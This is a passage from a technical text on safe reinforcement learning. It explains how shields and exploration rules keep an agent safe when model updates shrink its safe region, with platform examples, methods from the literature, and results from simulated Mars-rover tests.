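In a simulator, a reset ends the episode and removes all further risk if the starting state lies in the new winning region. Otherwise, the agent is immediately outside the region again. A physical robot needs someone to fetch it, and it may be at risk while it waits. If a technician can reach platform 2 within two steps, waiting has a risk of 3.96% and is safer than moving back. With three steps, the risk of waiting rises to 5.88%, so the robot should move back by itself.

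Control can also pass to a backup controller. The agent then has only the backup's guarantee for that state, and there may be none, because designers usually check backups in normal situations and being outside the safe region is not normal. Galesloot and colleagues point out a similar weakness in an offline learning method that assumes an older policy is safe and returns to it wherever data are sparse. They apply the shield to the older policy too, removing its blocked actions and spreading their probability equally over the permitted ones.

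### Keeping the old shield for a while

If the old shield still permits an action in the agent's current state, the system can keep using that shield until the episode ends. The agent can then continue acting, but the old safety guarantee no longer holds because it relied on a model that the data have contradicted.

On platform 2, the old shield from version 2 happens to work correctly, since it blocks staying and permits moving back. But once the agent is on platform 1, the shield permits it to return to platform 2, and every return adds to the risk.

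A better option is to keep the old shield only until the agent enters the new W, then install the new one. On platform 2, this limits the agent to one 5% risk. It does not bound the risk in general, because the old shield may let the agent wander outside W for a long time. The return rule avoids this, so the old shield is useful mainly when the solver has not yet computed the return probabilities.

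### Entering only where the agent can return

The designer can also try to keep the agent out of places that a later update might exclude from W. Keeping the agent inside the current W is not enough. For example, a pit with a solid floor belongs to W because the agent can stay there safely forever, but if later data show that the floor can collapse, the agent has no way out.

Moldovan and Abbeel restrict exploration to policies that let the agent return home. Somebody may recall the agent at a random time, for instance because its fuel is running low. A policy is safe at level 0.98 if, after the recall, a single return policy brings the agent home with probability at least 0.98. This probability is taken over the agent's belief, a distribution over possible models, so one bad but unlikely model does not rule out a move.

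The agent needs a single return policy for all the models because it may not know which way back works. If the way home is on the left in one model and on the right in another, a return exists in both, but the agent can still choose wrongly. Averaging the models into one does not solve this. Suppose a door is open with probability 0.8 and otherwise locked for good. In the average model, every attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying eventually gets through, but in reality it fails to get home 20% of the time.

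Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so the method of Moldovan and Abbeel uses a bound that is quick to compute. It takes the average model and subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. For the door, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and the average model needs 1.25 attempts. This gives a return probability of at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The true probability is 0.8, so the bound puts the risk of not returning at twice its true value. Every policy that passes is safe at the chosen level, but the method also rejects some safe policies.

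The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. Success was measured by the drop in entropy, meaning uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required safety level | Drop in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

Raising the required safety level from 0.70 to 0.98 reduced what the rover learned by nearly four fifths, and at a level of 1.0 safe exploration was impossible. The rover without any requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. With a requirement of 0.98 computed from the average model, the rover did as badly as with no requirement. These figures come from a single map, so the ratios may not hold on other maps.

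Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, use the worst plausible case instead of an average. In their setting, the agent knows where each action leads but not which places are safe. It takes noisy measurements of a safety value, such as the steepness of the ground, and assumes that this value changes gradually from place to place. A new state joins the safe set only if

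1. the lower confidence bound at a known safe state, minus the largest possible change over the distance, is still above the safety limit;
2. the agent can reach the new state in one step from the old safe set;
3. a path through states that meet the first condition leads back to the old safe set.

Intersecting the confidence intervals ensures that the safe set never shrinks, so no update can exclude the agent. With this method, the agent provably, with high probability, never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything that it can safely reach and return from, up to a chosen accuracy.

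In a test on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground in 525 measurements. Without the third condition, it quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. The experiment used narrower intervals than the theorem requires and did not intersect them to determine the safe set, so it shows that the method is practical but does not test the guarantee.

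A shield with a learned interval MDP can use the same idea by computing the worst-case return probability and blocking moves to states where it is too low. However, this also stops the agent from taking any one-way route, even a safe one. In the crossroads environment, both roads are one-way, so the rule would forbid them if the target were the starting state.

### Keeping a margin around the boundary

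A margin keeps the agent in states that would remain safe if the model turned out to be somewhat wrong. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, measure it by the number of disturbances that a state can tolerate. A disturbance is an event outside the normal model that overrides the agent's move. The designer lists where disturbances can lead, but not how often they happen. For a safety game, the calculation can go as follows:

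1. Start with the losing region L.
2. Treat every state from which one disturbance can lead into L as a bad state, and solve the game again. The states that drop out of W tolerate no disturbance.
3. Add these states to L and repeat. The states that drop out in the next round tolerate one disturbance, then two, and so on.
4. Stop when no state drops out. The remaining states tolerate any number.

Every round except the last removes at least one state, and each round solves one ordinary game, so the time is at most quadratic in the number of states for a graph of limited degree. Neider and colleagues extend the idea from safety to many other requirements, also with only polynomial extra work.

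In version 2 of the platforms, suppose that a disturbance can push the agent one platform to the right, and off the edge from platform 2. The agent can then survive no disturbances on platform 2, one on platform 1 and two on platform 0. A shield that requires a tolerance of one disturbance keeps the agent on platforms 0 and 1, so the agent is inside the winning region when version 3 arrives. But it gets no rewards or data from platform 2. On a grid of 20 × 20 tiles surrounded by a drop, where a disturbance pushes the agent one tile, a tolerance of one excludes the 76 outer tiles, or 19% of the map, and a tolerance of two excludes 36%.

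A probabilistic shield can leave a margin by setting a stricter risk threshold for entering a state than for keeping that state in the safe region. For example, if the agent may move to platform 2 only when the estimated risk of moving back is at most 4%, the estimate can later rise to 5% without removing platform 2 from the region. But if the true risk is 4%, an upper confidence bound on it will almost never fall to 4%, so the shield will keep blocking a move that the normal 5% threshold would eventually permit.

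### Changing shields only between episodes

Brorholt and colleagues replace the shield only at the start of an episode, when the agent is in the starting state. An update therefore cannot leave an agent outside the safe region in the middle of an episode, but the agent can still end up outside it by chance.

Waiting until an episode ends to install a new shield limits exploration only slightly when episodes are short. With episodes of 100 steps, the average delay is about 50 steps. Over the 33 updates in the earlier schedule, newly permitted actions are unavailable for about 1,650 steps out of a million. The delay is a greater problem for safety, when the new shield would have blocked an action that has become dangerous.
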